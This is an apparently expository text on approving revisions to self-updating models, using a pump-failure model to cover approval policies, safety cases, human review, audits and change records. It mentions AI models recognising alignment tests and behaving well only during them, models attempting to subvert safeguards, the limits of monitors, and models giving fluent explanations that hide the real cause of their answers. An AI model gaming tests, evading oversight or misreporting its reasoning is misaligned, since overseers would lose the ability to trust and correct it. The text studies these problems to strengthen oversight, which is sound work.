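The company can reduce this risk by limiting the overall chance of a false approval. If it expects 20 proposals and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any useless one, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each test at 0.25%. Each test then needs a little more than twice as much data to keep its power at 80%.

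Small losses can add up over successive revisions even when every test gives the right answer. Suppose the company scores a model by the share of failures that occur among the 200 pumps with the highest forecasts, and the current model scores 80%. The company accepts a revision that scores up to one percentage point lower than the model it would replace, because some revisions have other advantages, such as needing fewer measurements. A model that scores 79% passes, then one that scores 78%, and after ten approvals the score can be down to 70%.

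A new drug sometimes only has to be not much worse than an existing one, so if each trial compares a new drug with the latest one, the standard can gradually fall. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether it could happen to medical software under the kind of modification protocol that the FDA had just proposed.

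One study simulated a manufacturer that could propose any change to its model, including a new structure or new inputs. The study scored each model on its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A revision was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five points worse on the other.

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the model in use on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was acceptable on its own, but any two in a row together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

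The table gives the final model's sensitivity. The numbers in brackets are the highest average count of bad approvals in any 15-round period. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model.

| Policy | Declining proposals | Mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% (0) | 69.7% (0) |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% (15) |
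| Compare with the model in use | 71.5% (1.18) | 80.1% (0.02) |
| Compare with the original model | 77.9% (0.06) | 74.9% (6.3) |
| Compare with all approved models, within an error budget | 77.8% (0) | 79.9% (0) |

When the proposals were declining, comparing them only with the model in use led to bio-creep. About nine revisions passed, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. Comparing only with the original model largely prevented this but did poorly with the mixed proposals. The original was weak in that simulation, so once the software had improved, revisions much worse than the current model could still pass. The water company should therefore require each revision to pass against both its reference version, to limit total decline, and its current model, to protect later gains.

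The policy with an error budget is stricter. It compares each revision with every model approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. The expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round period must not exceed 0.2. Each revision's tests use part of this allowance, and that part becomes available again once the tests are more than 15 rounds old. Spread evenly, the allowance permits a significance level of a little over 1% per revision. If used allowance were never restored, it would eventually run out and no further revision could pass.

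Feng and colleagues also tried a version that adds to the allowance whenever a revision proves better than the best earlier model. They reward proven improvements rather than approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals just by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

This protection delays good revisions. In a simulation where each proposal came from retraining on more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. Averaged over all 40 rounds, however, sensitivity was 92.2% under the policy that approved everything and 82.5% under the error budget. The delay would have meant more missed diagnoses among patients in the early rounds.

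The error budget also assumes that the ranking of the models stays roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change frequently, the error-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. Some bad revisions had looked better when the policy tested them. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem by studying approval policies that control errors while the data shift. Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good revisions. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the revisions in between to the automatic policy.

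Another approach is to update the model continuously instead of approving one version at a time. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies ways to do this with performance guarantees for clinical models. Roughly, the guarantees limit how much the updated model's average error over time can exceed that of the original model left unchanged. The updated model could still do much worse in a particular month or for a particular group of patients. The guarantees also apply only to revisions within a form of equation that people fixed in advance, so they don't cover a structure that a system invents later.

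### Keeping test data useful

The company's locked-away records become less useful for testing each time the system learns a score on them. Suppose 20 versions of the model are equally accurate and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be almost two points too high. A system that adjusts its next proposal after every score can overfit the records further without ever reading them.

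Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout to control what the system learns. For each proposal:

1. Thresholdout calculates the score on the training records and on the protected records.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it reports the training score.
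3. If they differ by more, it reports the protected score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the threshold is two points, a revision that scores 81% on the training records and 80.5% on the protected ones will usually get the answer 81%. The system learns almost nothing about the protected records from that answer. A revision that scores 90% and 80% will get an answer near 80%, which shows that it has overfitted. The mathematical guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can depend on any single record.

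*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of protected records. In its alternative, which covers a wider class of hypotheses, researchers explore one part of the data freely and use the protected part only to confirm what they find. The water company could similarly tell the system only whether a revision has passed, which reveals less than a score. With 20 failures a year among 1,000 pumps, Thresholdout's noise could easily hide any realistic difference, so the company may do better to use each year's failures for a single round of tests.

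None of this helps if a structural revision needs a variable that nobody recorded. A model that uses water quality cannot run on old records that don't include it, so the company would have to go back to the test pumps and sample the water. Feng, Emerson and Simon note this limitation in methods designed for machine-learning competitions, which test every entry on the same data.

### What structural revisions need besides an accuracy test

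A new structure can be accurate and still cause errors elsewhere. Suppose one of the company's spreadsheets calculates how many repair kits to order by multiplying r by the number of new pumps. With r at 2%, the result is 20 kits. The revision lowers r to 1%, the rate in clean water, so the result falls to 10 kits, although the fleet still has 20 failures. The accuracy test will not catch this because the model's own forecasts are right. The company should list everything that uses a parameter or variable from the model and check that each quantity still means the same thing. It should also rename any parameter whose meaning has changed, so that the spreadsheet shows an error instead of an order quantity that is too low.

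Known limits are easier to check because the test doesn't require data on outcomes. A program can run the new model on thousands of invented pumps and check that the failure rate stays between 0 and 100%, never falls with age and is never lower in corrosive water. The second equation for the simple machine with friction would fail this kind of check because its output starts to fall when the effort exceeds about 13.

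A random sample of pumps resembles the data the system learned from, so testing on it can't show how the model will do under new conditions. Leaving a whole group out of the training data is a harder test. For example, the company could fit the model to pumps less than 15 years old and forecast the failures of older ones, or fit it to every site but one and forecast failures at the remaining site.

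New inputs also need their own tests. ContaCT is software that looks for blocked large vessels in brain scans. Its manufacturer might want to add information from patients' health records, but Feng, Emerson and Simon warn that such information can change over time, and so can the pattern of missing entries. The pump model could have a similar problem. If the software treats a missing water reading as 0, the value for clean water, its forecast for a new pump in corrosive water will drop from 3% to 1%.

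To check whether the new variable caused the improvement, the company can shuffle the water readings among the test pumps. If the forecasts remain about as accurate, the improvement came from something else, such as a new value for b.

Reviewers should also look for cases where the old and new models disagree most. For new pumps, the two forecasts differ by one percentage point. For thirty-year-old pumps, the old model forecasts 8%, while the new one forecasts 4% in clean water and 12% in corrosive water. A year of records from one of these older pumps provides about four times as much information about which model is right as a year from a new pump, so the silent trial should include as many older pumps as possible. An engineer can also inspect a few and judge which forecast is more plausible. If a program searches for disagreements among invented pumps, people have to limit it to realistic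 ones, which would exclude a 500-year-old pump, for example.

The same kind of search works for agents, such as the self-revising personal assistants described earlier. A program can look for requests that the old version refused and the new one carries out.

### Safety cases for training runs

Further training of a language model can change billions of parameters at once, and no single test can cover all the possible effects. Some researchers therefore want developers to combine their evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system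 is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

A safety case for the pump revision would start with a claim, such as "the new model is safe to use for scheduling repairs this year". More specific claims would support it: the forecasts are accurate on unseen pumps, no other software depends on the old meaning of r, and the crew can return to the old model within a day. Each claim would have its own evidence, so a reviewer could challenge them one at a time.

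OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a highly capable model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

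Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation for a training run has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the developer isolates and monitors the model. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI has to immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

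To make a case for starting a training run, a developer has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026 while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's point about new complexity suggests that a larger model could still behave in ways the smaller runs did not reveal, so the developer needs to update the case during the run.

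The main objection to a safety case is that it is only as good as its tests. If a model completes 300 test tasks without a violation, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1%, which would still allow up to about 10,000 violations in a million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. Robinson worries that the latest models may recognise alignment tests and behave well only during them, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests, but that tracking could also miss cases.

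Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the approach relies on listing risks. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it. This seems right, because a model that failed once may succeed at the next attempt.

Outside assessors may find gaps that the developer missed. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz calls them credible but says that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

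- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

It makes sense to examine the claim about detection first, because a lack of observed attempts would mean very little if monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion.

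## What human reviewers can check

Someone still has to read the test results and safety cases and decide whether a company should install a revision. Suppose the water variable has passed its tests, and an engineer at the water company receives the file.

She first has to understand that the new equation assumes corrosive water triples the failure rate at every age, even for a pump installed last week. She may well doubt this, because corrosion usually takes time to do damage. She then has to judge whether the evidence supports that claim or only a weaker one. The log might show more failures in corrosive water overall without showing that the increase is the same for new and old pumps.

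The reviewer also needs to know which explanations the system rejected. If nearly all the pumps in corrosive water came from one supplier, it is hard to separate the effect of the water from the effect of the supplier using the log. The system may have tried the supplier as a variable and dropped it because water quality fitted slightly better. The reviewer must also be able to reject the new model, which she can't do in practice if her manager has already told the crews to switch to it on Monday.

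A reviewer at a company can check a single forecast about a pump by inspecting the pump. A structural revision is harder to check because it changes thousands of forecasts at once, and a mistake in it may not show until the company uses the model under new conditions.

### Effective challenge and Article 14

The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the "effective challenge" described earlier from a model's development through its monitoring in use. Reviewers need expertise, independence and standing, but a person can have two of these and lack the third. An outside corrosion consultant may understand the water term and have no stake in it, but nobody at the company has to listen to her. The developer has the knowledge and influence but is judging his own work. The managing director can stop anything but may not understand the equation.

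The guidance also says that reviewers should examine the model's design and assumptions and compare its output with what happened. It adds that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This is sensible for a neural network, because nobody can read its assumptions off the weights. A reviewer can read the assumption in the pump equation directly, so there is no reason to skip it.

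Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the people who oversee a system in use powers such as overriding its output and stopping it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these overseers should also stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. According to the European Commission's summary, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

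These powers mostly concern the system's output. Under Article 14, the engineer could override the forecast for one pump or stop using the system, though stopping is a drastic way to reject one bad variable. The article does not list a power to refuse a new version and keep the old one. A company that wants its reviewers to have that power should put it in the contract with the provider.

The duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance also offers limited protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use contribute to over-reliance. A provider may satisfy the duty with an on-screen warning, but that won't help a reviewer who has to approve forty revisions in a morning.

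### Experiments on single decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews the research and describes two kinds of error that this bias produces: people follow incorrect advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission). An engineer who approves a wrong water term makes an error of commission. If she never asks about the supplier because the system's report doesn't mention it, she makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger with structural revisions.

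Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots went wrong around 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct the system's errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

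The rates at which people follow wrong AI advice can be much lower. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing advice from an AI system. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Answering first may have lowered these rates. The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice.

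Advice can influence reviewers' decisions without visibly changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), lay participants required strong evidence to say yes when they worked without recommendations and less evidence when they received them, although overall performance looked the same. A reviewer who sees "recommended: approve" at the top of a file might similarly start to accept weaker evidence, and her company would not notice this from her share of correct decisions.

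According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the system's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. So the file on the water variable should begin with the counts of failures in clean and corrosive water, which the engineer can check against the log, rather than a fluent paragraph about corrosion.

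Ben Green takes the most pessimistic view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that human oversight does not protect people from the harms of government algorithms, and that policies requiring it do further damage because they give agencies a false sense of security and let them adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the results. He would make agencies justify and evaluate an algorithm before adopting it, subject to democratic review, instead of relying on an official to catch each error.

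All this evidence concerns single decisions, and nobody in these experiments had to approve a change to a model, so the results may not carry over. A reviewer of a revision usually has more time than a pilot and can ask for more data, but she has far less practice and rarely finds out whether she was right. Green proposes moving attention from individual outputs to the system that produces them, so his argument supports taking the review of revisions more seriously, provided that reviewers can do it.

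### Changes to code and research

Software companies have the best records of people reviewing changes. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

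| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the additional ones without comment.

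The effects on quality are unclear. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, with an unusually strong commitment to AI. It does clearly show that reviewers did not keep up, and that the company's own measure of success, merged pull requests, did not reflect this.

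Open-source AI projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in 2,135 repositories for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. By June 2026, the rate for changes with traces of AI use was 36% of its level in early 2024, and the rate for other changes was 46%. Part of the fall may be due to wordier code. The share of changes that a person reviewed was steadier, at around 80% for changes with no sign of AI use, but it fell below 30% for accounts that submit changes in bulk.

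AI laboratories probably have the most AI-generated work to review, but the figures come from the companies. Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. By "led", it means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore".

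People can still judge AI-produced research when they know the subject well and have the time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

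These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and grading took days. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Both papers were plainly bad, so the study does not show whether the reviewers would have caught a subtle error in a good one. Ordinary expert review is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

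The writing also made review harder. One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". A system that explains a revision badly takes up the reviewer's time, as does one that proposes too many revisions.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum commentary compares them to a lawyer who checks AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. The water company could have its engineer build a small pump model by hand once a year, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

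### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether the people responsible for automated research understand what it has produced. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question a team about one piece of its work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Auditors spend weeks inside the laboratory learning its systems, and then follow its work as it develops.
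2. They choose a piece of work, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a fall in review comments. They study it without telling the team.
3. They call the team to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer the questions without AI help.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
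5. After a failure, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

The team has to thoroughly know the design, the code and the reasons for its choices, and be familiar with the results. Each important point needs only one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field knows.

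One of the paper's fictional examples shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has software that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best-scoring model. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could be promoted. The team fails the audit, although a colleague had reviewed every change to the software.

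In the other example, an engineer got an odd test result, repeated the test and reported the normal result he got from the repeat. His reasoning is weak, but he can describe what he did and admits what he doesn't know, so he passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. A pass therefore means that someone understands the work, which may still be wrong. The water company's engineer could explain the water term perfectly and still have approved the wrong variable.

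A team could try to pass the audit by studying its own code just before the meeting, sending its best talkers or reading out answers from an AI system. Short notice makes cramming harder, and the auditors can check who did the work, insist that those people attend, and fail a team they suspect of cheating. They also look for documents from the time of the approval as evidence that the team's understanding is not new. An AI system could have written those documents too, so the follow-up questions are the main protection. The auditors might also be lenient with a laboratory that pays them. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory does not choose the auditor.

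If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody had tried the method when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, there might be none, or the audits might be bad at finding them. Including a few pieces of work that a team is known to understand poorly, such as code it has just inherited, would help distinguish these explanations.

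### AI-assisted critique

AI systems can also help reviewers by criticising a revision before a person reads it. The main reason to use them is that they can read every revision in full. They can also be good at finding faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, for example that the agent had picked its test cases by hand.

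The AI review tools were worse at identifying which objections mattered. They listed the most damaging ones among many minor points, and the agents treated them all alike, usually by adding a caveat to the paper. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient. The tools' accuracy is also unknown, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. People should therefore choose the review tools and rank the objections themselves.

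A deeper objection is that the critic and the author may make the same mistakes, especially if they are versions of one model. Suppose three AI critics each miss 20% of flawed revisions. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. But if a tenth of the flaws are undetectable to all of them, all three will miss about 10%, even though each critic still misses 20% overall. A company that tests its critics one at a time would not discover this overlap.

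Critics from different developers may share fewer blind spots, but they can still lack the same information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two cases leave the same record and only one is acceptable, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors of the same record does not help. The paper gives the example of a reference to a scientific article that may not exist. Nobody can tell whether the article exists by rereading the reference, but they can find out by searching the literature. The proof also applies to a human reviewer who reads only the system's file.

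AI critics may also have automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too heavily on another program's assurances. It seems best for the engineer to write down her own view of a revision before reading the AI critique, then look for at least one piece of evidence that neither she nor the critic has seen.

### A review sheet for the friction term

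The simple machine from earlier shows what this involves. The system has 11 measurements at efforts from 0.2 to 4, and it proposes to replace work = θx with

work = θx / (1 + x/k)

where θ is 0.65 and k is 20. It could instead have kept the straight line and lowered θ from 0.65 to 0.563. The right-hand column gives what a reviewer of that value change would need.

| Question | Friction term | New value of θ only |
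|---|---|---|
| Which assumption changes? | Work no longer rises in proportion to effort | Not needed |
| What do the parameters mean? | θ is the efficiency before friction, and k is the effort at which friction halves the output | Not needed, as the equation is the same |
| What is the evidence? | The equation fits all 11 measurements to within the noise | Needed, with a direct measurement of the efficiency |
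| What did the system reject? | The equation 0.641x − 0.0251x², which fits almost as well, and every other equation it tried | Only a check that low and high efforts give the same θ |
| What does the new form imply elsewhere? | Output can never exceed 13, however great the effort | Not needed |
| What else uses θ? | A spreadsheet that multiplies θ by effort now ignores friction | Not needed, as the same sum still works |
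| Which decisions change? | Producing 2 units takes an effort of 3.6 instead of 3.1, and producing 5 units takes 12.5 instead of 7.7 | Needed (3.6 instead of 3.1, and 8.9 instead of 7.7) |
| What happens after a refusal? | The old model stays in use, with a warning that it overestimates output | Needed |

An engineer can answer some of these questions without data. She may know, for instance, whether a ceiling of 13 units is plausible for this machine. She may also know of a cause the system did not consider, such as a belt that slips under load.

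The sheet also shows the limits of the data in the file. The two proposals recommend almost the same effort for 2 units of work, which is within the tested range. For 5 units they differ widely, and no measurement in the file shows which is right. The reviewer should ask for one run at an effort of 10. At that effort, the friction equation predicts 4.33 units of work, the rejected equation 3.90, and the straight line with its new value 5.63. The noise is about 0.01, so a single run would distinguish all three. Until she has that result, she can approve the friction term only for efforts up to 4.

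## Records, audit and reversal

Suppose the engineer approves the water variable, and two years later a ten-year-old pump bursts and floods a street. The company has revised the model twice in that time. To find out why the crew had not overhauled the pump, an auditor has to reconstruct a decision based on a version of the model that is no longer in use.

### What an auditor has to reconstruct

To recalculate the forecast, the auditor needs that version's code, its parameter values and the pump's data as they stood on the day. Suppose the pump's water reading was missing at the time, so the software assumed clean water and gave a forecast of 2%, too low to justify an overhaul. A technician has since entered the correct reading, and the same code now gives 6%. An auditor who used today's data would wrongly conclude that the crew had ignored a high forecast.

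To explain where the equation and its values came from, the auditor also needs the records that the system learned from and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as which pumps it sets aside for testing. With a different seed, a search program may return a different equation. The software environment matters too, because computers round numbers, and a new version of a library may add them in a different order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A difference that small can change which of two nearly equal candidates the program selects. The company should therefore store the finished model as well as the data, seed and software used to produce it.

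To learn why people allowed the version into use, the auditor also needs the stated reason for the change, the test results the reviewer saw, and the approval with its conditions.

Storing a pump equation costs almost nothing, but one version of a large neural network can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A company could reasonably keep a full copy of every version it installed and only the scores of the experimental ones. It should not delete those scores, because the auditor needs to know how many candidates the system tried. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers, the company may be unable to get an old version. It can then keep only the inputs and outputs, unless its contract gives it access to more.

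### A completed change record

A change record documents what changed, why, on what evidence, who or what made the change, and who approved it. The table shows how the company might fill one in for the water variable, and how much of the record a monthly re-estimate of r would need under a pre-authorised change plan.

| Field | Entry for the new variable | For a new value of r only |
|---|---|---|
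| Version | 2.0, replacing 1.4 | Needed |
| Type of change | Structural revision, one variable added | Needed |
| Equation | r × (1 + b × age) becomes r_clean × (1 + b × age) × (1 + c × water) | Omit |
| Values | r was 2%, r_clean is 1%, c is 2, b stays at 0.1 | Old and new r |
| Changed meanings | r was the rate for any new pump, r_clean is the rate for a new pump in clean water | Omit |
| Reason | New pumps fail at 1% in clean water and 3% in corrosive water, which no values of r and b can express | Refer to the plan |
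| Source | Modelling agent, build 31, which tried 40 variables | Name of the updating program |
| Rejected explanation | Pump supplier, which fitted slightly less well | Omit |
| Data | Repair log to the end of 2024, stored copy | Needed |
| Seed and software | Seed 4417, software image 12 | Refer to the last record if unchanged |
| Test | Silent trial in 2025, with 5 failures in clean water and 16 in corrosive water | Score and the plan's pass mark |
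| Known limits | Few old pumps in corrosive water, so the tripling at that age is an assumption | Omit if unchanged |
| Other software affected | Repair-kit spreadsheet, changed on the same day | Omit |
| Approval | Engineer's name, date, permitted use and expiry date | Refer to the plan |
| Way back | Version 1.4 and the old spreadsheet, with the date of a successful test | Old value of r |

An auditor can use the test entry to check the decision independently. If the type of water made no difference and both groups had the same number of pumps, the chance of at least 16 of the 21 failures occurring in corrosive water would be about 1.3%.

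The short form is safe for r because people can read the equation and see that only r's value changed. It would be a poor record for a neural network, which can switch to a different method while its architecture stays the same. Records for a neural network should include results on a fixed set of test cases for every update. Even for r, each entry should give the distance from the reference version, so that an auditor can see gradual drift without adding up two years of entries.

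### What the rules require

In Appendix 1 of Guideline E-23, OSFI lists the information that a Canadian financial institution should hold on its models. Six fields apply to every model: an identifier, a name and description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and the origin. For a model with more than negligible risk, the institution also records 11 others:

- the version and the date it went into use
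- the reviewer and the approver
- dependencies and data sources
- approved uses and limitations
- the date of the latest review, the monitoring status and the date of the next review

An institution could correctly fill in all 17 inventory fields for version 2.0 of a model without recording how it differs from version 1.4, because the inventory is a list of models and isn't meant to track changes to their equations. Elsewhere in the guideline, OSFI expects model owners to establish a rationale explaining the need for a change before they modify a model. It also expects institutions to keep retired models and their documentation for "a set period", which each institution chooses.

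The EU AI Act has separate rules for documentation and logs. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to be kept up to date. *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, including "relevant changes made by the provider" during the system's lifecycle. Smaller firms may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

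*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying a substantial modification. The article doesn't expressly require each entry to name the model version, although an auditor can hardly use the log without it. A non-binding guide to records from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) includes the version and configuration parameters among the usual contents of a log.

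| Item | Guideline E-23 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version number | Version and its relation to earlier ones |
| What changed | Not an inventory field | Description of relevant changes |
| Reason for the change | Part of the model rationale | Rationale for key design choices, with no express duty for changes |
| Test results | Documented review, with its date in the inventory | Test reports, dated and signed |
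| Software environment | Dependencies | Versions of relevant software |
| Random seed | Not named | Not named |
| How long to keep it | Institution decides | 10 years for documentation, at least 6 months for logs |

OSFI therefore comes closest to requiring the reason for a structural change, though it requires the same for any modification. Under the AI Act, adding a variable is arguably a key design choice whose rationale must be included in the updated documentation, but a provider could argue that describing the change is enough.

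AESIA's guide to technical documentation recommends recording the reason for a change, along with the date, the version, the change itself and the test results before and after. In its example, two large clients want an employee-promotion system to work faster. The update sheet contains the clients' comments, the changes to libraries, architecture and interface, and the sections of the documentation that the provider rewrote. A sheet like this would give an auditor most of what the pump record contains, except the rejected explanations and a way to reverse the change.

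*Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market, so records of later changes may be kept for much less time. If a provider launches a system in 2028 and changes its structure in 2036, the duty to keep the documentation on that change could end in 2038, unless the revised version counts as a new system.

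The six-month minimum for keeping logs is a bigger problem. Article 19 of the Act sets it for logs under the provider's control, and Article 26 sets a parallel rule for those the deployer holds. With 1,000 new pumps, the company needs more than six years of records to detect a true rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, so it could lawfully delete the evidence long before anyone could notice the error. However, the Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which should mean years for failures this slow. Data-protection law may require earlier deletion of logs that contain personal data.

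### Why the system's own explanation is not enough

An agent that proposes a revision can also write the "reason" field. Its explanation may be correct, but a language model produces it like any other text, so it may not describe what led to the proposal. If the search had picked the supplier instead of water quality, the agent could have written an equally fluent paragraph about poor seals.

Experiments have shown that a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible and leave out the actual cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and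 colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These hints were artificial and both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

If reviewers more often approve revisions that have convincing explanations, and the system learns from their approvals, it will learn to write convincing explanations whether or not they are accurate.

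The auditor should therefore treat the agent's account as a claim and check it against records kept by the surrounding program, which can save every candidate the agent tried and its score, the code it ran and the files it opened. Suppose the agent says it chose water quality because corrosion damages new pumps, but the records show that water quality scored best of 40 variables and that the agent wrote its explanation afterwards. Water quality may still belong in the model, since it passed the silent trial, but the auditor now knows to rely on the trial rather than the explanation.

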